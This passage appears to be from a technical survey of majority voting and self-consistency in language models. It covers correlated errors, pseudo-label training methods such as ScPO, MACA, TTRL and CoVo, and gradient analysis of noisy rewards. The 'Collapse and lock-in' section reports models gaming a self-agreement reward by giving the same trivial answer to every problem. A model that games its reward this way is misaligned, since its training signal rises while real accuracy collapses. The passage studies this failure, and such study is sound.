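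Suppose two models each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent and their errors were spread evenly over the wrong options, both would be right 36% of the time and both would choose the same wrong option 5.3% of the time, so the expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.413. If they actually agree on 70% of questions, $\kappa_p$ is 0.49. The full measure uses the probabilities each model gives to the options instead of just its chosen answers.

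Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers and found that similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Unlike Kim and colleagues' measure, CAPA also counts agreement on correct answers, so two models can score above zero just because the same questions are easy for both. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend. Together, the two studies are good evidence that a group of strong models is less diverse than the number of models suggests, at least on multiple-choice tests and for models available by early 2025.

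### Humanity's Last Exam kept the questions that models failed

*Consensus is Not Verification* reports an accuracy of 5.7% on Humanity's Last Exam (two questions out of 35), where guessing would give 50%. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues take this as evidence that models systematically favor wrong answers. However, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that they tested each proposed question on leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly.

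This filter can make the majority answer look far less accurate than it is on expert questions in general. Suppose every model answers the same 800 of 1,000 yes/no questions correctly and misses the other 200. The filter would keep only those 200, so a new model with the same strengths and weaknesses would score zero on the test, although it could answer 80% of the original questions correctly.

The result is still meaningful despite the filter. Single samples from the five newer models were right only 10–28% of the time. If these models had made mistakes independently of the models used for screening, the screening would not have pushed their accuracy below 50%, so the low accuracy suggests that the two groups share some of the same errors.

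Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this. The filter tends to keep questions with a wrong key, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions from the exam had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer. At that rate, about six of the 35 yes/no questions would have a faulty key, too few to bring 5.7% up to 50%. But those physics questions weren't limited to yes/no answers, so the rate may differ here.

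The filter also explains why the surprisingly popular rule seemed to point the wrong way on these 35 questions. Models usually get them wrong, so reversing almost any rule based on the models' answers will work. Reversing the surprisingly popular rule's choices gave 80% accuracy, and reversing GPT-oss-120B's plain majority vote would have given about 91%. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues instead conclude that the rule's signal can't be trusted because its direction changes between tests.

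Their account of the other tests is also hard to reconcile with their data. They report that the reversed rule performed near chance on those tests, but on BoolQ the original rule was right 60–82% of the time for individual models, so the reversed rule would have been right only 18–40% of the time. An appendix describes large gains from the original rule on Humanity's Last Exam, but for individual models it scored between 8% and 29%, about the same as majority voting.

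In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) give a stronger reason to doubt the surprisingly popular rule. They analysed crowds of different models, each at least as accurate as guessing. Instead of asking the models to predict each other's answers, they estimated those predictions from how the models' answers coincide. They proved that, on average, the correct answer's lead under the rule is no larger than under a majority vote. They attribute this to language models showing less of the systematic bias that the rule corrects in people.

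### Majority voting in mathematics doesn't use a verifier

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues write that aggregation succeeds in mathematics "because verifiers can filter out wrong answers". That is true of methods that generate many solutions and check each one, but not of a majority vote, which only counts answers. In the 2022 experiments, the researchers used the answer keys only to score the winning answers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used the answer keys for the four yes/no sets in the same way.

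Their own mathematics results contradict the claim. The most common answer was wrong on 3.9–25.8% of MATH problems, so voting gave the correct answer on the other 74–96% without any checking.

A verifier can also find a correct answer that only a few samples contain. In the log that Bay and Yearick analysed, a perfect verifier would have been right almost twice as often as Llama's majority vote. But Denisov-Blanch and colleagues point out that a verifier can't help when every sample is wrong.

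Agreement between different models can also improve on a single model's vote without an external checker. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate answers to each question, and several methods were used to select one. Choosing by agreement across models beat ordinary self-consistency on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points. *LLMs as a Jury* attributes the gains to differences between the models' errors. Kim and colleagues found that errors can be correlated across models, but they can still differ enough for another model's opinion to be useful.

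### What can be concluded without a checker

The claim that models share errors holds despite both objections, because the two leaderboard studies and the MATH results support it as well as Humanity's Last Exam. Agreement among five models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five independent experts, even if the models come from different companies.

The narrow result about polling also holds, at least for the factual and forecasting questions, where asking these models for a one-word answer 25 times rarely made them much more accurate. The broader claim that voting can't improve accuracy without a verifier doesn't hold, because whether voting helps depends on how a model's answers are spread, not on whether anyone can check the result.

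Denisov-Blanch and colleagues are also right that you can't tell from a unanimous vote whether it is correct. If all 125 votes are yes, the correct answer could still be no. Confidence scores don't solve this. Prelec and colleagues showed that the same votes and confidence levels can occur whether the correct answer is yes or no.

Looking at many questions together can provide more information. If a crowd of models is usually right, the models that agree with it most often are probably the more accurate ones, and their votes can count for more. Ai and colleagues derived the best weights for models that make errors independently once the correct answer is fixed. A model with accuracy $x$ on questions with $K$ options should get the weight

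$$w=\ln\frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x}.$$

On yes/no questions, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the better model can outvote five of the weaker ones. If all the votes are equally accurate, as with repeated samples from one model, the weights are equal and the rule becomes a majority vote.

Ai and colleagues estimated each model's accuracy from how the models agreed, without an answer key, and report that the resulting weighted votes consistently beat a plain majority in their experiments. The method assumes that every model does at least as well as guessing. On the 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, all five models did worse than guessing, and a method that rewards agreement would tend to give the most weight to the models that most often make the common mistake.

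## Training a model to prefer its most consistent answers

Voting takes extra computation for every answer. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, tried doing the voting once, during training. They had PaLM-540B answer each training question 32 times at a temperature of 0.7 and kept only the responses that ended in the most common answer. They then fine-tuned the model, training it further to reproduce those responses. The majority answers served as pseudo-labels, so the training questions needed no answer key.

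On GSM8K, accuracy with a single response rose from 56.5% to 73.5%, almost the 74.4% that the original model reached by voting. With voting, the trained model scored 82.1%. Fine-tuning on the final answers without the reasoning raised single-response accuracy to only 61.6%. Training on questions from six datasets also helped on tests outside those six, such as AQuA, where accuracy rose from 35.8% to 39.0%.

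The model also trained on majority answers that were wrong. Huang and colleagues argue that these do little harm, because a wrong answer usually wins with fewer votes and each vote supplies one training example. An answer with 8 of the 32 votes, for instance, supplies only 8 examples. On GSM8K's training questions, an answer's share of the votes was a well-calibrated estimate of its accuracy. The argument is weaker for a model like gpt-4.1 on GPQA, where Ding found that nearly half of the high-agreement majority answers were wrong.

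The method helped UL2 much less, raising its majority-vote accuracy on GSM8K from 6.4% to 7.9%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model's smaller capacity. A model that is rarely right also has few correct majority answers to learn from.

### Direct preference optimization

Fine-tuning on majority answers doesn't use the responses that lost the vote, but a method that compares responses can learn from both the winning and losing ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced such a method, called DPO, for learning from human preference labels. DPO trains the language model directly to make the preferred response more probable relative to the other one, without first training a reward model on the labels.

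Let $y^+$ be the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one. DPO compares the probabilities under the model in training, $p_\theta$, with those under a frozen copy from before training, $p_{\text{ref}}$:

$$h=\beta\ln\frac{p_\theta(y^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\beta\ln\frac{p_\theta(y^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-)},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-h}}.$$

Training lowers the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$ by raising $h$. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point. At the start the two copies are identical, so $h$ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the preferred response's probability and halves the other's, then with $\beta=0.5$, $h$ is 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.41.

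Rafailov and colleagues expected people to choose the preferred response in each pair, but the formula doesn't depend on who chooses, so a program can do it by any rule.

### The ScPO loop

In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (ScPO), Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025) labeled the response whose answer got more votes as "preferred". No person compares the responses, so the pairs record the model's agreement with itself and contain no information about what people like. Building pairs to reflect human preferences is a different problem, because there is usually no final answer to count.

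One round of ScPO works like this:

1. Show a model four problems from the training set and have it write a similar one, without an answer.
2. Sample eight responses to each old and new problem, and count how often each final answer occurs.
3. Drop the problem if its most common answer has less than half the votes.
4. Pair a response that gives the most common answer with one that gives the least common answer.
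5. Train the model on the pairs, then start the next round with the trained model.

The loss adds two things to DPO. If $V(y)$ is the number of votes for the answer in response $y$, $k$ is the number of samples, and $|y^+|$ is the length of the preferred response, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ScPO}}=w\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\frac{\alpha}{|y^+|}\ln p_\theta(y^+)\right],\qquad w=\frac{V(y^+)-V(y^-)}{k}.$$

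The term with $\alpha$ rewards the model for making the preferred response more probable in absolute terms. DPO alone doesn't guarantee this, because $h$ also rises when both responses become less probable but the rejected one's probability falls more.

The weight $w$ gives more influence to pairs with a wider vote margin. If 10 of 16 samples give the most common answer and 1 gives the least common, the weight is (10 − 1)/16, or about 0.56. If the votes were 8 and 4, the weight would be 0.25, so that pair would contribute less than half as much for the same change in probabilities. A tie has a weight of zero, so it does not affect training.

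### Results with Llama models from 2024

Prasad and colleagues trained Llama-3 Base 8B, an open-weight model from 2024, for two rounds on GSM8K and on MATH. They compared ScPO with three other ways of training on the model's responses. The first was Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning on majority answers. The second paired responses using scores from ArmoRM, an external reward model. The third used the answer key (the "gold" labels) to pair correct responses with incorrect ones. The table gives accuracy in percent after two rounds, first for a single greedy answer and then for a majority vote among eight answers.

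| Training | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, vote | MATH, greedy | MATH, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 51.8 | 14.5 | 18.2 |
| Pairs from reward model | 50.1 | 61.3 | 18.1 | 22.6 |
| Fine-tuning on majority answers | 56.7 | 62.6 | 17.0 | 20.2 |
| ScPO | 63.9 | 71.1 | 19.7 | 24.6 |
| Pairs from answer key | 64.3 | 72.6 | 20.3 | 26.9 |
| ScPO plus answer key | 66.6 | 74.8 | 20.5 | 26.9 |

These scores are low by current standards, but the comparison between rows matters more than their level. With greedy decoding on GSM8K, ScPO and the answer-key run differ by about five of the 1,300 test problems. ScPO had an advantage in the second round because it also trained on about 5,100 generated problems. But the two were just as close in the first round (61.0% and 61.4%), when both used only existing problems. With Llama-3.1 Base 8B, the greedy results were also close, but the answer-key run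 was clearly better on GSM8K after a vote (79.6% compared with 75.1%).

Most of ScPO's advantage over fine-tuning came from training on pairs, not from weighting them. On GSM8K, accuracy was 62.6% with every weight set to 1, so the pairs added about six points and the weights a little over one. Prasad and colleagues write that the weighted loss was better in all cases, but on MATH the unweighted version had higher voted accuracy after two rounds (25.6% against 24.6%).

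The reward model did worse even though its developers had trained it on data from GSM8K and MATH. It ranked an incorrect response above a correct one more often than the vote count did. The vote count produced more ties, but ScPO ignores them.

ScPO still relied on some labels. Prasad and colleagues used about 800 problems with known answers from each dataset to choose the vote threshold and to decide which version of the trained model to keep. The new problems came from Llama-3 Instruct 8B, which they suspect may already have been trained on the answers to these datasets. Without any known answers, the gain might be smaller.

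They also tested ScPO on ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues. Starting from Llama-3 Instruct 8B and taking 16 samples per puzzle, they raised the share of puzzles solved from 11.6% to 18.1%. One round of training with the reward model left it at 11.3%. Much larger models from the same year scored 17.2% (Llama-3 Instruct 70B) and 14.3% (Claude 3 Haiku). The ScPO model solved nine more puzzles than the 70B model, but it had been trained on some of the test puzzles, though without their solutions. Nearly all the improvement was on easy puzzles, where accuracy rose from 40.0% to 58.2%. On hard puzzles it rose from 0.4% to 2.5%, below the 70B model's 3.6%.

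### How vote share relates to accuracy

Prasad and colleagues measured the relationship between votes and correctness with Somers' D, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. D was 0.80 on GSM8K, 0.68 on MATH and 0.92 on ZebraLogic. On GSM8K, it rose with the number of samples, from 0.39 with two to 0.65 with four, 0.80 with eight and 0.89 with sixteen.

These values measure something different from Ding's correlations, which look much worse. Prasad and colleagues included only the most and least common response to each problem, so a high D can come mostly from common answers being right more often than rare ones, which is what ScPO needs to build good pairs. Ding tested whether a majority answer is more reliable when agreement is high than when it is low.

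D was lowest on MATH and highest on ZebraLogic, and the form of the answers is a likelier reason than the difficulty of the problems. A ZebraLogic solution is a whole table, so two wrong solutions rarely match by chance. Prasad and colleagues suggest that D was lowest on MATH because the problems are hard, but the models solved even fewer ZebraLogic puzzles.

On all three datasets, the model's answers agreed with each other more after each round of training. Prasad and colleagues give three probable causes: the model became more accurate, preference training reduces the variety of a model's responses, and ScPO teaches the model to give in one attempt the answer it would have reached by voting. Of these, only the gain in accuracy makes agreement better evidence of correctness.

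The accuracy figures from the second round fit the third cause. Greedy accuracy rose by 2.9 points on GSM8K and 2.4 on MATH, while voted accuracy fell by 0.4 and 1.1 points. A third round added less than a point to either greedy score. The first round must have done something more, because it raised voted accuracy on GSM8K by almost 20 points. The starting model had not been trained to follow instructions, so part of that gain may come from learning to lay out a solution and state an answer in the expected form.

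### What the vote threshold can and cannot catch

A generated problem may be impossible to solve, for example if it leaves out a number. The model's answers to such a problem usually scatter, so the threshold removes it, along with solvable problems on which the model is mostly guessing. Prasad and colleagues tested four thresholds on MATH and checked the preference pairs against the answer key. In the table, the margin is the accuracy of the preferred responses minus that of the rejected ones, and the last column is greedy accuracy after one round of training.

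| Minimum vote share | Pairs | Margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,700 | 18 points | 15.4% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 44 points | 16.3% |
| 50% | 1,800 | 57 points | 17.4% |
| 70% | 700 | 68 points | 14.8% |

A stricter threshold gives cleaner pairs but fewer of them, and at 70% there were too few to improve much on the untrained model's 14.5%. At a 50% threshold, only about 600 of the pairs came from the 6,700 original training problems, and the rest came from generated problems.

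The threshold can't remove a wrong answer that the model repeats. With a margin of 57 points, the preferred response could still be wrong in up to 43% of pairs. The weight makes these pairs count more when the model repeats the wrong answer more often. If seven of eight samples share a mistake and the eighth is correct, the weight is 0.75, and training makes the correct response less likely. If all eight share the mistake, there is no pair to train on unless further sampling produces a different answer. Prasad and colleagues took eight more samples at a temperature of 1.2 to find responses to reject, and in a case like this the rejected response could be the correct one.

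Repeated rounds can add to the problem, because a model whose answers become more consistent will pass a fixed threshold more often. Prasad and colleagues raised the threshold in the second round, to 70% on GSM8K and 60% on MATH. *ConsistRM* (2026) reports this kind of drift in reward models trained without human labels. Simple self-training brought those models only marginal gains, mainly because the pseudo-labels became more biased late in training.

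### Taking the majority after a debate

In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the majority answer by letting the samples influence one another. In their method, Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA), three copies of a model answer a question, read one another's responses, and answer again. Responses that agree with the majority of the second answers count as preferred. The researchers tested several training methods, including reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement with the majority. Methods that learned from both majority and minority responses, such as DPO, gave the best single-response accuracy in ten of twelve combinations of model and test.

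They also ran DPO on the majority from before the debate, as a stand-in for unweighted ScPO. The table shows how many percentage points each version added to the accuracy of a single response.

| Model | MATH, vote before debate | MATH, MACA | GSM8K, vote before debate | GSM8K, MACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B | 2.3 | 16.7 | 15.9 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3B | 3.4 | 12.5 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Phi-4B | 0.1 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 7.3 |
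| Llama-8B | 3.7 | 17.1 | 12.9 | 18.2 |

MACA did better every time, but the stand-in is weak because it appears to count only the three first-round answers. Prasad and colleagues found that votes over so few samples are much less informative than votes over eight. MACA also put the other copies' responses into the training prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a better majority. Some of the figures are unstable, since another table in the same paper shows no gain for Phi-4B on MATH with the same method.

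Part of the improvement came from models finishing more of their answers, because Samanta and colleagues cut responses off at 256 tokens and training made the models more concise. For Qwen-2B on GSM8K, the share of debate responses without a readable answer fell from 13.8% to 0.6%. The effect is clearest on GPQA, where Qwen-2B's score rose from 0.5% to 16.8%, still below the 25% expected from guessing. Samanta and colleagues cite this gain as evidence that the training generalises. They also report that the gains persist without the token limit.

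Like ScPO, MACA performed about as well as training with an answer key. Llama-8B, trained with DPO and giving a single response per question, scored 46.4% on MATH after training on debate majorities and 45.1% after training on correct answers.

Debate can also create a majority for a wrong answer. In one example, a couple has an 8 pm flight, has to check in two hours early and needs an hour to get to the terminal. The three copies first said the couple should leave by 7 pm, 9 pm and 5 pm (the correct answer). After reading the other answers, the copy that said 7 pm switched to 9 pm. ScPO's threshold would have dropped the question when the answers split three ways. After the debate, 9 pm had two of the three votes, so the correct response became the one to reject.

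## The majority vote as a reinforcement learning reward

ScPO counts votes once per round and then trains on a fixed set of pairs. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced a method that recounts the votes as the model changes. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program gives each of a model's responses a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. For mathematics problems, the reward usually comes from an answer key. TTRL takes it from the vote:

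1. Sample 64 responses to a question.
2. Take the most common final answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every response with that answer and 0 to the rest.
4. Update the model on 32 of the responses.
5. Repeat, using the updated model to produce the next votes.

"Test-time" means that the model trains on the same questions it will later be tested on. It never receives the answers.

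### One update, worked through

Zuo and colleagues ran TTRL mainly with GRPO, which compares each response with the others to the same question. If response $j$ has reward $r_j$, and the group's rewards have mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$, the response's *advantage* is

$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\bar r}{s}.$$

Training makes a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

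Suppose the correct answer is 18, and a model answers 26 in five of eight samples and 18 in the other three. The majority answer is 26, so the five wrong responses get a reward of 1 and the three correct ones get 0. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each wrong response therefore has an advantage of 0.375/0.484 = +0.77, and each correct one has −0.625/0.484 = −1.29. An answer key would reverse the signs, giving the correct responses +1.29 and the wrong ones −0.77, so on this question the majority vote pushes the model toward the wrong answer.

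As the majority grows, the update pushes harder against each sample that disagrees with it. If seven samples answer 26 and one correctly answers 18, each of the seven has an advantage of +0.38 and the correct one has −2.65. If all eight agree, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the update.

### What TTRL gained

Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on each test. The table gives the accuracy of a single response, in percent, before and after training.

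| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
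| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The paper's headline figure is a 211% improvement on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, or about eight more of the 30 problems. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which was already trained to reason at length, also improved, from 51.7% to 69.2%, but Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero.

The gains averaged 24 points on MATH-500 but only about two on GPQA, where one model got worse. Most of these models started close to 25% on GPQA, the score expected from guessing, so many of their majority answers must have been wrong. Ding also found agreement less informative on GPQA than on AIME.

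Training improved the models beyond their original majority answers. Before training, a majority vote over 64 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of MATH-500 problems. After training, a single response was right more often than that, and the majority vote was right on 85.2%. Training the model on one test also improved its scores on the others, and memorising answers couldn't explain those gains.

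Some of the improvement may come from models learning to give their final answer in a readable form. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with an answer key, and the share of responses with no readable final answer fell from a third at the first step to 16% by the eighth. They also cite earlier evidence that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, and most of the models in the table are Qwen models.

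Wilson and colleagues used results from several papers to calculate how much of the gain from training with an answer key each method recovered without one. TTRL recovered about 110%, but the comparison favours TTRL because it trained on the test questions, while the model with the answer key trained on others. Shafayat and colleagues' voting method, which used separate training problems, recovered 55% to 100% in four runs. Other researchers reward a model for confidence or for low entropy in its next-token probabilities. INTUITOR, which rewards confidence, recovered 76% to 111% in six settings.

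### Collapse and lock-in

A model can earn the full majority reward without solving anything. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, point out that a model answering "0" to every mathematics problem would always agree with itself. Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, describe a run in which Qwen2.5-3B learned to do this on science problems. Once a model does this, the vote can't correct it, because unanimous samples all have an advantage of zero.

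Collapse can follow a period of real improvement, as it did in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat et al., 2025). The training reward doesn't reveal the collapse, because it measures agreement and keeps rising as the model converges on any answer, right or wrong. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the gap between the majority reward and true accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15 during training on votes, but stayed at 0.09 to 0.10 during training on true answers. Measuring that gap requires an answer key for at least a sample of the questions.

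A model can also become fixed on a wrong answer to one question while improving on others. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 55% and the correct one has 45%. With eight samples and ties broken at random, the wrong answer wins the vote 61% of the time. If a few updates raise its probability to 70%, it wins 87% of the time, so each win makes the next more likely. Zhang, Yao and colleagues include a proposition that a policy (the model in training) converges on the answer it initially favoured. The wrong answer may start with a larger lead on the problems that a reasoning model still misses, since Althoubi found that long reasoning concentrates errors.

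Lin and colleagues (2026) observed an early period of training, which they call the correct-answer extinction window, when the correct answer still survives, but only as a minority. After this period, a wrong majority is almost irreversible. They detect the period during training by tracking how often the majority answer changes.

In the 55/45 example, the correct answer still wins 39% of votes at the start, so chance matters most while the answers are close. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this problem for TTRL with an online version of DPO. It criticises earlier methods because they make training robust but don't adjust to how reliable a small vote is on each prompt.

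### Checking attempts before they vote

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, use an external tool to verify sampled attempts before the vote. They target what they call false-popular answers, whose vote share grows each round because training keeps rewarding the model for them.

In the example with five votes for 26 and three for 18, suppose the tool rejects three of the wrong attempts and none of the correct ones. Then 18 wins by three votes to two, and the update pushes the model towards it. The tool only has to catch enough mistakes to change the winner. An earlier experiment on overriding the vote gives some reason to expect this to work, because running programs corrected majority answers that further written reasoning did not.

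TTRL's main attraction is that it needs only the model and the questions, and this method gives up part of that. It suits calculations better than questions that no program can check. Also, if the model misreads a problem and writes a program for the wrong equation, running the program will confirm the wrong answer.

### Abstaining when the consensus is weak

*What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats an answer as correct only when the vote meets a strict standard of consensus. If eight samples split three, two, two and one, for example, this standard would keep the model from being trained towards an answer that only three samples gave, as it would be under a plain majority reward. The method also uses negative labels to rule out some answers without settling on one too early.

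RESTRAIN, a method by Yu and colleagues, gives the pseudo-labels graded weights and penalises low-confidence responses. According to Wilson and colleagues' compilation, it raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average accuracy on six tests from 38.0% to 51.0%, compared with 51.4% for training with an answer key. For OctoThinker-8B, the average rose from 19.2% to 35.8%, compared with 39.6% with the key. On the four mathematics tests alone, RESTRAIN gave Qwen3-4B-Base about 80% of the gain that training with the key did.

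A consensus rule catches mistakes when the samples disagree, but like the vote threshold in ScPO, it can't catch a wrong answer that most of the samples repeat.

### Rewarding the whole path

Zhang, Yao and colleagues found that the steps leading to a correct answer tend to point towards that answer early and keep doing so, while the steps leading to an incorrect one shift between answers for longer. Their method, CoVo, bases its reward on this difference.

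CoVo first collects the different final answers that the samples gave. After each step of a path, it measures how far the model is from each answer $y$. If $s_i$ is the question plus the reasoning so far, the distance is the average negative log probability of the answer's tokens:

$$d(s_i,y)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j=1}^{|y|}\ln p(y_j\mid s_i,y_{<j}).$$

A path's *consistency* is the share of these points at which its own final answer is the closest. Its *volatility* is the position of the last point at which another answer is closer, as a fraction of the path's length. Suppose a path has ten points, numbered 0 to 9, and its own answer is the closest at points 3 to 9 only. Its consistency is 0.7 and its volatility is 0.2. If a path's own answer is the closest at only four of the ten points, and the last point at which another answer is closer is point 8, its consistency is 0.4 and its volatility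 is 0.8.

The simplest reward subtracts average volatility from average consistency among the paths that share a final answer. That gives 0.5 for the steady path and −0.4 for the wavering one. To limit the effect of outliers, Zhang, Yao and colleagues prefer a version that treats each path as an arrow with length $c_i$, its consistency, and angle $v_i$, its volatility. For a group of $m$ paths with the same answer, the reward is

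$$r=\frac1m\left\|\sum_{i=1}^{m}c_i(\cos v_i,\sin v_i)\right\|.$$

Dividing by $m$ removes the automatic advantage of a popular answer, so three steady paths to 18 can earn more than five wavering paths to 26. However, unlike the simple subtraction, this version penalises volatility only when it differs between paths. If all the paths in a group are equally volatile, their arrows point the same way, and the reward is just their average consistency. Zhang, Yao and colleagues state that the two versions respond to volatility in the same direction, but this doesn't follow from the formula.

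CoVo also adds a "curiosity" bonus for less predictable steps, to keep the model from settling on one style of reasoning. On mathematics problems, it did about as well as training with an answer key. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 47.0% to 51.2% with CoVo, compared with 51.8% with GRPO using the answer key. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 65.4% to 68.2% with CoVo, slightly more than with GRPO or RLOO, another method that used the key.

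The reward still comes from the model's own predictions, so a path that introduces a mistaken formula in its first line and applies it consistently would have high consistency and low volatility.

### Why wrong votes can give a useful update

The usual explanation of majority-vote training considers each question separately. The vote returns the model's most common answer, so training can make the model surer of that answer but gives it no information about whether the answer is correct. On this view, scaling up the training reinforces the model's existing preferences, right or wrong, and gains should run out once the model consistently gives the answers it already favours. Wilson and colleagues attribute this view to Zhang, Yao and colleagues and to He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), whose paper on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM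 Training?*, shares several authors with *TTRL*.

Wilson and colleagues argue that this overlooks how a model learns. A training step adds up the gradients (the directions in which to change the weights) from many questions and applies the sum to the same weights. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect on the model's output on its own question, and wrong labels matter mainly if many of them push the weights in a common direction.

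They compare the majority-vote update, $G_{\text{mv}}$, with the gold update, $G_{\text{gold}}$, which true answers would produce from the same responses:

$$G_{\text{mv}}=(1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}}+E_\perp.$$

The number $\beta$ is the *shrinkage*, the share of the gold update that is missing from the majority-vote update. The vector $E_\perp$ is perpendicular to the gold update, and the ratio of its length to the gold update's length, $R_\perp$, is the *misdirection*. Shrinkage only makes the step smaller, as a lower learning rate would, while misdirection changes the step's direction.

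Whether misdirection survives depends on how the errors add up. A hundred steps of one metre in random directions leave a walker about ten metres from the start, while a hundred steps in the same direction cover a hundred metres. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $B$ questions have wrong labels. Let $s_e$ and $s_g$ be the typical lengths of one question's error (at right angles to the gold update) and its gold gradient. Let $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ be the average alignments between the errors and between the gold gradients of different questions, where 0 means no shared direction. Then

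$$R_\perp^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

For Qwen3-4B-Base, gold gradients had an average alignment of 0.022 on questions with a correct majority. The following estimates use that value for $\rho_g$ and assume that half the labels are wrong and that the errors are the same length as the gold gradients. Misdirection is 0.27 with 256 questions and 0.07 with 4,096 if the errors have no shared direction, but it stays near 0.5 at any batch size if the errors are as aligned as the gold gradients.

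### Testing whether the errors cancel

Comparing the updates directly is difficult because even two gold updates from different questions point in noticeably different directions. Wilson and colleagues randomly split the questions into halves and compared updates across the halves using the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. If $X$ is the cosine between a majority-vote update and a gold update, $Y$ between two gold updates, and $Z$ between two majority-vote updates, the corrected cosine is

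$$c_\infty=\frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}.$$

It estimates how closely the two kinds of update would align without the noise from the choice of questions. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the three values were 0.834, 0.842 and 0.831, which give an estimate of about 1.00. The estimate was also close to 1 for the other four models, although the 95% interval for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ran from 0.92 to 1.07.

Errors on different questions were about as weakly aligned as they were with a random reward. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had some correct responses but a wrong majority answer. The batch update still made a correct answer more likely on 82% of them. Some of what the updates share may be formatting, because a response with no readable answer gets zero reward from both the majority vote and the answer key.

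Wilson and colleagues then tried rewards with different kinds of error on the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The length rule in the table marks the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right.

| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Corrected cosine with gold |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key, 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Answer key, 20% flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
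| Answer key, 30% flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Vote weighted by the model's certainty | 23.3% | 0.975 |
| Answer of one randomly chosen response | 18.9% | 0.961 |

The two ways of flipping 20% of the labels show clearly that the pattern of errors can matter more than their number. The comparison between voting rules is harder to interpret, because the majority vote also made far fewer errors than the others. The certainty-weighted vote doesn't quite fit the theory, since its errors were almost as unaligned as random flips, yet its 95% interval lies below 1.

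### What the training runs showed

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same sequence of problems, once rewarding answers that matched the majority vote and once rewarding answers that matched the true answer. At step 20, the majority answer was correct on only 35% of the training problems. Even so, training on the vote produced 98% of the update that training on true answers produced, with a misdirection of 0.24, an angle of about 14 degrees.

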